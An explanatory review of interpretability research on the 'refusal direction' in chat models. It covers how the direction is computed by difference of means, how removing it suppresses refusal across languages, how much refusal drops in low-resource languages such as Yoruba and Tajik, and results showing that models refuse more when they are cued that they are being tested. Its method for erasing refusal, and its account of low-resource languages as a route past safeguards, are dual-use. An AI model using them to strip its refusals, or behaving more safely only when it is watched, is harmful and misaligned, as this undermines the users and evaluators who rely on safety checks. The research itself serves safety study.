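# The refusal direction across languages, and steering as a way to carry safety from English to other languages

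## What a refusal direction is and how it is found

A refusal direction is a pattern in the internal numbers of a chat model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and it largely governs whether the model refuses a request. Researchers find it by comparing the numbers that harmful and harmless requests produce, and they test it by altering those numbers while the model runs. The first work of this kind used English prompts. Researchers turned to other languages because models are less safe in some of them. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that three chat models often answer harmful requests in languages with little training text, such as Amharic and Yoruba, although they refuse such requests in English. If one direction governs refusal in all these languages, developers might carry safety over from English by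 altering the model's numbers along that direction, without collecting new training data for each language.

Refusal comes from training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. At that stage, it has no particular tendency to decline anything. They then train it to act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example replies, including some refusals, and adjust its weights (the numbers set by training) until it imitates them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's replies, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of replies they prefer more likely. A model trained this way usually answers harmless requests and declines harmful ones, but it may comply with a cleverly worded harmful request (a jailbreak) or refuse someone who asks how to kill the lights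 in a room.

Training of this sort treats safety as a yes-or-no judgement on the request. Some developers have since adopted other methods. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and rewards partial or redirected help, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) points to a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. The multilingual studies mostly use three freely downloadable model families from 2024, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. These models tend to begin refusals with a few stock words, which makes refusals easy to count.

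### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Before a prompt reaches the model, software wraps the user's words in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In Llama-3.1-8B, five template tokens follow the user's last word. Although these tokens have no content of their own, they matter a good deal.

For every token the model holds a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. This list is the token's activation. It changes as it passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens (attention), processes the list with a small network of its own (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), and adds both results to what was there before:

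$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the activation of token $t$ after layer $l$. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the activation of the prompt's last token into probabilities for the first token of its reply. By then, the layers have largely determined whether the reply will begin with "Sorry" or "Sure".

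Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where lengths and angles obey the same arithmetic. Earlier research had found that properties such as the sentiment of a text or the truth of a statement correspond to directions in this space. For a behaviour to have a direction, activations that extend further along the direction should go with more of the behaviour, and pushing an activation along the direction should change the behaviour. A thermometer meets only the first requirement, because its reading rises with the temperature of the room, but warming its bulb doesn't warm the room. Most of the care in the procedure below goes into the second requirement.

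### Averaging, subtracting and intervening

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that refusal meets both requirements in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing one direction from the residual stream suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They showed this only in English, which left open what happens in other languages.

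Their method needs surprisingly little data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, who follow it closely, use 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a direction and a further 32 per language to choose among candidates. The harmful prompts come from public collections such as AdvBench, the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. At a given layer and token position, the researcher averages the activations of each group and subtracts:

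$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This is the difference of means. Dividing it by its own length gives a vector of length one, $v = r / \lVert r \rVert$, which keeps the direction and discards the size. The score of a prompt $x$ is then its projection, the distance its activation $h(x)$ extends along $v$:

$$s(x) = h(x)^{\top} v$$

(Wang and colleagues use the phrase "refusal score" for something else, the log-odds that a reply begins with a typical refusal word. That number describes the model's output, whereas the projection describes its interior.)

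Removal subtracts from the activation whatever part of it lies along the direction, and leaves everything at right angles to it alone:

$$h'(x) = h(x) - \left(h(x)^{\top} v\right) v$$

Addition pushes the activation along the direction by an amount $\lambda$:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \lambda v$$

The original method adds the direction at a single layer but removes it at every layer and token position. A plausible reason for the difference is that a later layer can write the direction back in after its removal at an earlier one.

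As an invented example, suppose activations have two entries and average (1, 1) on harmless prompts and (4, 5) on harmful ones. The difference of means is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average scores 1.4 and the harmful average 6.4. A new prompt at (3, 3) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, between the two averages. Removing the direction subtracts 4.2 times the unit direction, or (2.52, 3.36), and leaves (0.48, −0.36), which scores zero. Adding two units of the direction to the original prompt moves it to (4.2, 4.6), which scores 6.2. If the model refused every prompt scoring above 5, it would answer the original prompt but refuse it after the addition.

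Removal sets every prompt's score to zero. Harmless prompts in this example average 1.4, so removal changes them too, and a researcher has to check how much. For addition, strengths from different papers cannot be compared directly, because the papers multiply vectors of different lengths. Aziz and colleagues vary their multiplier between 0 and 3, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a multiplier of 100 on Gemma-2-9B, a model that Aziz and colleagues also use.

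### Choosing a layer and a position

Each combination of layer and template position after the user's prompt yields its own difference of means. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives up to 160 candidates (32 layers times five positions), most of little use. In the earliest layers, the model has done little processing of the request. Elsewhere, the difference may separate the two groups of prompts well without influencing the model's reply.

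To test whether a candidate direction causes refusal, the researcher removes each candidate in turn, measures how far refusal of harmful validation prompts falls, and favours the one with the largest drop. Because a model reduced to gibberish also stops refusing, the researcher also compares the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts with and without the removal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which applies the selection rule of Arditi and colleagues, rejects candidates with a divergence of 0.1 or more and also requires that adding the direction to harmless prompts induces refusal. Wang and colleagues allow a divergence of up to 0.2.

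Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of candidate matters on Llama-3.1-8B in English. Removing the selected direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. When they instead removed a candidate from layer 12, the model still refused everything and its MMLU score fell to 65.8. Removing a candidate from layer 3 roughly halved refusals but lowered the model's score on a science-question test from 52.4 to 32.8. All three vectors were differences of means between harmful and harmless prompts. Finding a refusal direction therefore also requires selecting among the candidates, and this selection is what justifies saying that the direction causes refusal.

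Usable refusal directions tend to come from a model's middle layers. Aziz and colleagues averaged activations at the final token over prompts in ten well-resourced languages, and chose layer 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 for Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues found that the first and last of the five template tokens were the most effective positions for extracting a direction from Llama-3.1-8B.

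The difference of means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts on average, including differences unrelated to harm. Prompts about weapons, for example, also differ from prompts about recipes in vocabulary and subject. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen3-1.7B the raw difference of means absorbed the topic of the questions and how current they were, while a trained classifier isolated the wording with which the model begins to decline. Those refusals were admissions of not knowing an answer, so the finding applies to safety refusals only by analogy. But any difference of means can pick up unrelated differences between prompts, which is one more reason to judge a direction more by the effect of removing or adding it than by how it was computed.

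The 2024 result also has exceptions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it replies, removing the direction read at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Removing a direction read at the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing one averaged over the whole reasoning eliminated refusal in 88% of cases, but it did so by making the output incoherent, which is the failure that the check on harmless prompts is meant to catch. Even in models where a single direction works, later studies have found others that also control refusal, as *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, notes in its review of the field. "The" refusal direction is therefore best understood as one effective way to control refusal in a particular model.

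### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The usual way to find a refusal direction is to compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. A well-trained model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so this comparison can't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by examining harmful prompts that a model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

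The researchers read activations at the last token of the user's own words and at the last token of the template. At the end of the user's words, activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, and this mostly held even for harmful prompts the model went on to answer and harmless prompts it went on to refuse. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. A good part of the decision to refuse seems to form on the template tokens that follow the user's words. When the researchers left those tokens out, refusal of harmful AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B.

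Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each place. In Llama-2-7B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer in Llama-3-8B, the model refused 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added and 100% with the refusal direction added. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

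To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers used a task in which recognizing harm and sounding like a refusal lead to opposite words. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, where the correct answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

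This is better evidence than the angle between the vectors, since activations at two token positions may differ for reasons unrelated to safety. It is not conclusive, because "No" is itself a word used to refuse. The refusal direction could raise the perceived harm a little while pushing more strongly toward "No", and the test would measure only the net effect. The test does show that the two vectors are not interchangeable.

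Models vary in how often they recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness reading and tested it on harmful requests that each model had answered. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama-2-7B, but 59.3% in Llama-3-8B and 54.6% in Qwen2-7B, so nearly half of the harmful requests that Qwen2-7B answered also registered internally as harmless. The harmfulness and refusal readings also often rise and fall together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) built both directions in the same way and found that they gave similar results. On a scale set by 10,000 harmless prompts, its refusal reading was 6.3 to 8.3 standard deviations above baseline for refused requests and 2.5 to 3.1 for answered ones, and its harm reading separated the two groups similarly.

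The distinction matters for other languages because a model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and still failed to refuse. Papers use the terms inconsistently. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes the normalised difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts at the last token and calls it the refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues construct a vector in nearly the same way, also at the last token, and call it the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues use that name for a different vector, which they read before the template begins. The token position a vector comes from is therefore a better guide to what it represents than its label. Wang and colleagues keep the name "refusal direction" and describe their analysis as lying downstream of the point where the model identifies harm.

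### Two hypotheses about other languages

Wang and colleagues had reasons to expect that a refusal direction found in English might work in other languages. Earlier studies had shown that language models share much of their internal representation across languages, and that models trained mostly on English often use it as a pivot, passing through something close to English even when the prompt and reply are both in another language. People also refuse requests in every language.

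There are two hypotheses about how refusal directions work across languages. The English-centric hypothesis is that the direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. The universality hypothesis makes the stronger claim that directions computed from any of the languages the model handles are roughly equivalent, so German or Thai prompts would produce one as good as English prompts do. The English-centric hypothesis could be true even if the universality hypothesis is false. If a model converts every request into a partly English form before choosing a reply, the English direction would work in every language, but a direction computed from Thai prompts might pick up peculiarities of Thai and fail in other languages. Carrying safety from English to Thai requires only the English-centric hypothesis. The universality hypothesis, if true, would tell us more about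 how the model is built, and it would make English one possible source language among many.

Both hypotheses need a qualification because of how a direction is chosen. The procedure measures how much a candidate direction reduces refusal, which is hard to do in a language where the model rarely refuses. Wang and colleagues discard harmful prompts that the model shows no inclination to refuse, and they identify the words that typically begin a refusal for each model and language. For Llama-3.1-8B, that word is "Ich" in German but the English "I" in Yoruba, which suggests that even when the model refuses Yoruba prompts, it starts in English. They therefore restrict the universality claim to safety-aligned languages, those in which a given model reliably refuses harmful requests, and use German, Chinese and Thai as their main non-English source languages.

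That restriction makes it very hard to extract a direction from the languages with the weakest safety, where one would like to apply it. Yoruba was the only such language among the 14 that Wang and colleagues studied. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, chosen because its authors could check the translations by hand. It uses a scale of language resources on which a lower class means less material. Polish is in class 4, Thai in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1.

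## How often models refuse the same request in different languages

The simplest way to compare a model's safety across languages is to send it the same harmful requests in each language and count how often it refuses. Most of this evidence comes from PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang and colleagues made by using Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Each language has the same 572 harmful test requests, so if a model answers more of them in Korean than in German, the difference shouldn't come from what the requests ask for.

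Something then has to read thousands of replies in 14 languages and decide which ones are refusals. Wang and colleagues use WildGuard, an open classifier that reads a request together with the reply and judges whether the reply refuses. WildGuard is less reliable outside English, as *Minionese* notes, so both papers translate non-English replies back into English before classifying them. Every reply that WildGuard doesn't class as a refusal counts as compliance. Wang and colleagues obtained these compliance rates, in per cent, for a selection of their languages:

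| Model | English | German | Polish | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B answered about 11 of the 572 requests in English and about 474 in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B, the safest of the three models in nearly every language, still answered more than half of the Yoruba requests. Between these extremes, the rate doesn't always rise as a language's share of the web falls. Japanese makes up a larger share of the web than Thai, yet Llama answered 25% of the Japanese requests and 10% of the Thai ones. Either something besides the amount of text matters, or the scoring is unreliable in Japanese and Korean. Results from other judges make the scoring explanation quite plausible.

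Wang and colleagues highlight every rate above 10% as a sign of weakness. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B is weak in ten of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, the three they use as safety-aligned source languages. In practice, then, "safety-aligned" means that a model refuses most harmful requests in a language, but not necessarily nearly all of them.

### Languages with less text

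Yoruba was the only language in the original PolyRefuse with very little text available. Aziz and colleagues again used Google Translate to add Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, which brought the total to 23 languages. They also tested 500 harmless requests per language to count false refusals. Developers seldom publish what their models trained on, so the researchers grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages have more than 1% of it, medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

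Their figures, in per cent, are refusal rates, so here a high number on harmful requests is good:

| Model | Harmful requests, high-resource | Harmful requests, medium-resource | Harmful requests, low-resource | Harmless requests, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

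On average, the models refuse harmful requests half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and most of the drop is between the medium-resource and low-resource groups. In low-resource languages, the models still refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, so they keep some ability to tell the two apart.

Refusal rates in the same language differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen refused 22.9%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a request that was harmful. Its selectivity in Yoruba is only 3.7 points, because it refused 39.8% of harmless requests as well as 43.5% of harmful ones. That 43.5% is its highest rate in the six low-resource languages, so counting only harmful requests would have made Yoruba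 look like a relative success. Excluding Yoruba lowers the average rate of false refusals in low-resource languages by about a third, to 6.5%.

A larger Qwen model has the same problem. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* tested Qwen2.5-14B with the PolyRefuse prompts and WildGuard, and found compliance rates of 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The number of native speakers predicts these rates poorly. Belarusian has a much lower rate than Tajik or Yoruba but only about 5 million native speakers, compared with 8 million for Tajik and 47 million for Yoruba. The scale of language resources predicts the rates better, since it puts Belarusian in class 3, level with Thai and well above Bashkir and Tajik.

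Belarusian's closeness to Russian may also help, but closeness to a bigger language isn't enough by itself. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, and Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian. Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Persian in the Arabic alphabet, which perhaps stops the model from treating the two as related. Because Belarusian's refusal rate is so far from both English's and Tajik's, the paper calls it partially aligned instead of placing it on one side of the 10% line.

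Researchers disagree about whether refusal declines gradually or drops suddenly as text in a language becomes scarcer. *Minionese* reports a sharp drop between the second and third of its four resource tiers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and prompt version in the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese), but in only 31% of those in the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Qwen's share fell from 88% to 50%, and Aya's from 75% to 31%.

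Each of these tiers has only four languages, so the results depend heavily on where the boundary falls. Hindi and Swahili are both in the third tier, but on plainly translated prompts, Llama complied with 15% of harmful requests in Hindi, while Qwen complied with 96% and Aya with 95% in Swahili. Aziz and colleagues put Hindi in their medium group and Swahili in their low one. All three models in *Minionese* become much less safe somewhere in this range, but the data are too limited to show that safety drops sharply at a particular level of resources.

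### What the counts leave open

A model may comply with a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but still doesn't refuse. Aziz and colleagues point out that these failures look identical from the outside, so counting how often a model complies can't distinguish them. That requires measurements inside the model. The distinction matters because a model that doesn't recognise the harm has to learn more about the language, whereas one that does might need only a stronger push towards refusal.

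A model may also fail to refuse because it didn't understand the request, which is less dangerous. Aziz and colleagues use a judge instructed to count a garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly declines. That rule is sensible for measuring refusal, but it means that a non-refusal isn't always a harmful answer. It also makes low false-refusal rates less reassuring, because a model that replied with nonsense to everything would have a low rate too.

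*Minionese* tries to exclude such cases by discarding replies that are in an unexpected language, contain invalid characters or are under 20 characters long. Almost every reply passed. But the filter doesn't check what a reply means, so a fluent paragraph that doesn't address the request still passes.

Studies that count harmful answers separately from refusals find that some responses are neither. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports a compliance rate of 24% but an attack success rate of 16% for Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested three models in six languages and found that Qwen3-32B usually refused under 20% of harmful requests, but its rate of harmful answers was only moderate.

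A low rate of harmful replies doesn't always mean that models are refusing. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave models harmful requests and a tool they could call, and examined the replies they wrote without calling it. Across ten models and seven languages, only 2.0% of those replies were harmful. But in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up just 65.5% of the replies in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. Some of the other replies came from models that couldn't understand the request or answer it in that language, and these models could become less safe if they got better at the language.

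### Errors of translation and judgement

Machine translation can distort the comparison at two points. If Google Translate garbles a harmful request into a harmless one, the model's answer is still counted as compliance. If the reply is translated poorly back into English, WildGuard classifies a text that differs from what the model wrote. Both errors should be more common in languages with little text, which are where the gap appears.

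Wang and colleagues checked their prompts by translating them back into English and scoring how close they were in meaning to the originals with SBERT, a model that measures sentence similarity. On a scale where 100 is identical, Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4, the lowest of the languages they list. Aziz and colleagues ran a similar check and got 91.8 for harmful prompts in Yoruba, with Khmer lowest at 88.1. SBERT comes in several versions, which may explain the difference, so the scores are more useful for ranking languages within a paper than for deciding whether a translation is good enough. A stilted, word-for-word translation can also score high when translated back, and Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't measure whether a prompt sounds natural or means the same thing in another culture.

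Human checking of translations is limited by how well the checker knows the language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that its author reviewed every translation, relying on her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to assess Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. She is least confident about Bashkir.

Aziz and colleagues avoided most of these problems by also testing their three models on IndoSafety, a collection of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Without steering, Qwen refused 6.0% of them, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%, so bad translation alone does not explain low refusal. These rates are weak evidence about the effect of language itself, because there is no matching English result and the prompts differ from those in AdvBench. Many concern privacy, misleading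 information or local religious and ethnic tensions, and they ask for harm less bluntly than AdvBench prompts do. Gemma's 70.3% refusal rate on translated prompts in low-resource languages may overstate how often it refuses harmful requests in those languages.

Automatic judges also make errors. Aziz and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each reply in its original language. A reply counts as an answer if it contains any substantive part of what the user asked for, even with warnings attached. Human annotators tested this judge by labelling 600 replies, 100 in each low-resource language, and agreed with it on 92.5% of them. Agreement ranged from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili.

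In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge labeled a response a refusal and the annotators labeled it an answer. The judge counted 146 refusals in the sample and the annotators counted 127, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably somewhat lower than the published ones. The annotators used machine translations, so they would have made some of the same errors as the judge, and comparing their labels would not reveal those errors.

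The audit covered only low-resource languages, but the judge's most doubtful results are in other languages. Aziz and colleagues rescored the same replies with two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Llama's refusal rate in Korean was 50.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 57.5% with Qwen3Guard and 95.6% with PolyGuard. The WildGuard result of Wang and colleagues corresponds to about 71%. Depending on the judge, Llama appears either much less safe in Korean than in English or almost exactly as safe, and the spread for Japanese is nearly as large. A likely reason is that many of the replies mix a refusal or a warning with some useful content, and the judges classify such replies differently, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

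The evidence for the low-resource gap is stronger. PolyGuard doesn't cover those languages, but Qwen3Guard covers four of the six. Switching to Qwen3Guard raised the average measured refusal of harmful requests by only 0.4 points for Qwen, 3.8 for Gemma and 1.0 for Llama, which is far less than the drop of 24 to 57 points from the high-resource average. The switch affected results on harmless requests more, raising Qwen's false refusals by 12 points on average, so estimates of selectivity are less reliable than estimates of refusal.

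### Larger and commercial models

Most of these figures come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models don't show a uniform gap between languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured refusal of harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. With a cue suggesting ordinary use, Qwen2.5-72B refused 75.9% in English, 78.9% in Hindi and 59.8% in Tamil. Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% in English but 93.0% in Kannada. The same paper reports refusal rates between 64% and 81% for Qwen3-32B, while *Lost in Translation?* found rates mostly under 20%. The two papers used different prompts and languages, and such a large difference suggests that absolute refusal rates can't be reliably compared between studies.

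The paper also varied what the prompt implied about the setting. An explicit cue that the model was being tested raised refusal in all 24 combinations of model and language. For Qwen3-32B, refusal rose from 80.9% to 91.5% in English and from 63.8% to 88.9% in Kannada, which cut the gap between the two languages from 17 points to under 3. If models behave this way in general, a safety test that is recognisable as a test will understate how much less safe they are in languages other than English.

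*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports that Gemma-4-31B, one of the newer open models, directly answered between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo, a Nigerian language. There is little independent evidence on commercial models. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, estimates that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. It used only 14 prompts per language, so a single prompt changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points. The order of the four African languages could easily be due to chance, but the gap between English and Igala is less likely to be.

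Developers report safety results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* described single-turn tests of harmful requests that were run only in English. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these is a low-resource language by the Common Crawl measure, and a harmless response isn't necessarily a refusal.

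Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's harmless-response rates as high, but its chapter on multilingual performance tests ability and does not cover refusal. No 2026 frontier model appears to have public refusal rates for low-resource languages, so it is unknown whether these models refuse as reliably in Yoruba or Amharic as in English.

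## Removing the direction as a test of cause

Removing the English refusal direction tests whether a model's refusals in another language depend on it, which counting refusals alone can't show. Suppose the Thai prompts a model refuses also score high along the English direction. The direction might help produce those refusals, or it might only track something that accompanies them, such as the harmfulness of the requests. To find out, the researcher subtracts the direction from the model's activations, sends the same prompts again and recounts the refusals. The prompts, weights and judge stay the same, so any refusals that disappear depended on what the researcher removed.

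Arditi and colleagues call a direction necessary for refusal if removing it stops the model from refusing, and sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse. To test necessity, they remove the direction twice in every layer, before and after attention adds its result, so the model can't carry it forward at any point.

Whether a model needs the direction to refuse can depend on its system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message). Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several models to remove the direction, which has the same effect as removing it at run time, and tested them on 159 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one, which contains explicit safety rules. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen-7B behaved about the same with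 or without a system prompt. So in Llama-2, something other than this direction could still prevent harmful answers when the default system prompt was present.

Failed removals are harder to interpret than successful ones. If removing a direction computed from Thai prompts leaves English refusals intact, English refusal may rely on a different direction, or the two languages may share a direction that was poorly estimated from the Thai prompts. This ambiguity matters a lot for languages in which models seldom refuse.

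### English directions in other languages

Wang and colleagues used English prompts to compute refusal directions for models in four families, Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They then removed each model's direction while it answered the PolyRefuse test requests in all 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language, whatever the script or language family. Even Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had refused reliably in most languages, began to comply. In Yoruba, where Gemma already answered 57% of harmful requests, removal raised the figure to 87%.

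These results support the English-centric hypothesis. If the direction captured only how English requests are worded, or how English refusals begin, removing it would have had little effect on Thai and Arabic refusals.

The replies counted as compliance vary in how harmful they are, as the paper's samples show. One test prompt asks for a social media campaign to shame overweight people, and Gemma-2-9B refuses it in every language shown. With the English direction removed, the model plans a cruel campaign in English, Spanish and Dutch. In Korean, it accepts the task but designs a campaign that encourages people to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues call this a shallow jailbreak and report that such replies are a fairly small share. The Japanese reply similarly promotes loving one's shape, and the German one warns that its ideas may come across badly.

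The judge counts all of these as compliance because the model didn't refuse. But the model seems to keep some of what it learned about harm in training, even after the direction is removed. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

### Directions from German, Chinese and Thai

The universality hypothesis also requires that the direction can be computed from languages other than English. Wang and colleagues computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and removed each from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In every case, compliance approached or exceeded 90% across the safety-aligned languages. Removing any of the three directions raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from about 58% to over 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also worked well in other languages.

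In these languages, then, a model's refusals depend on a direction that researchers can find using prompts in any of several other languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms of refusal seem fundamentally independent of language, but removing the direction isn't enough to establish this. A model that uses English as a pivot could give the same result, because activations from Thai prompts would then contain the English refusal direction.

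Aziz and colleagues asked whether combining languages gives a better direction than English alone. They pooled a direction from ten high-resource languages and removed it at each layer in turn to see where it mattered. Removal cut refusal of harmful requests to nearly zero at layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, and to below 15% at layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal stayed much higher when they removed the direction outside the middle layers.

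The pooled direction reduced refusal more than the English direction did in Qwen and Gemma, and by a similar amount in Llama. This may be because averaging over ten languages cancels features specific to English and leaves more of what the languages share. But the pooled direction also drew on more prompts, and it was tested on requests in the same ten languages it came from, which gave it an advantage over the English direction in nine of them. The comparison shows that the English direction is good but probably not the best available. The test left out low-resource languages such as Amharic and Khmer, so it doesn't show which direction works better in them.

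### Sixteen combinations of source and target

The models usually refuse in all the source languages discussed so far. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also tried Yoruba, where refusal is less common, and found that its direction transferred poorly to other languages in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and somewhat better in Gemma-2-9B. Because they tested only one such language, they couldn't tell whether the problem was specific to Yoruba.

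*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* by Anastasiia Ivanova addresses that question. She computed a refusal direction from prompts in each of four languages (English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik), then removed each direction from Qwen2.5-14B while it answered harmful requests in all four. The table gives the percentage of requests the model complied with for each combination of direction and request language. The numbers in brackets are corrected for how often the model complied before the removal.

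| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.57) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.26) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

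Removing the Tajik direction raised the model's compliance with English requests from 4.9% to 33.2% but left its compliance with Tajik requests unchanged at 92.0%. The Tajik result is a ceiling effect, since compliance has little room to rise when a model already answers nearly everything. Without the correction, the table is misleading because the higher Tajik rate makes the direction seem to work far better in its own language.

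Ivanova therefore divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means that removal eliminated every refusal, and 0 means that the number of refusals didn't change. For the English direction and Bashkir requests, the result is

$$\Delta = \frac{0.977 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = \frac{0.098}{0.121} = 0.81$$

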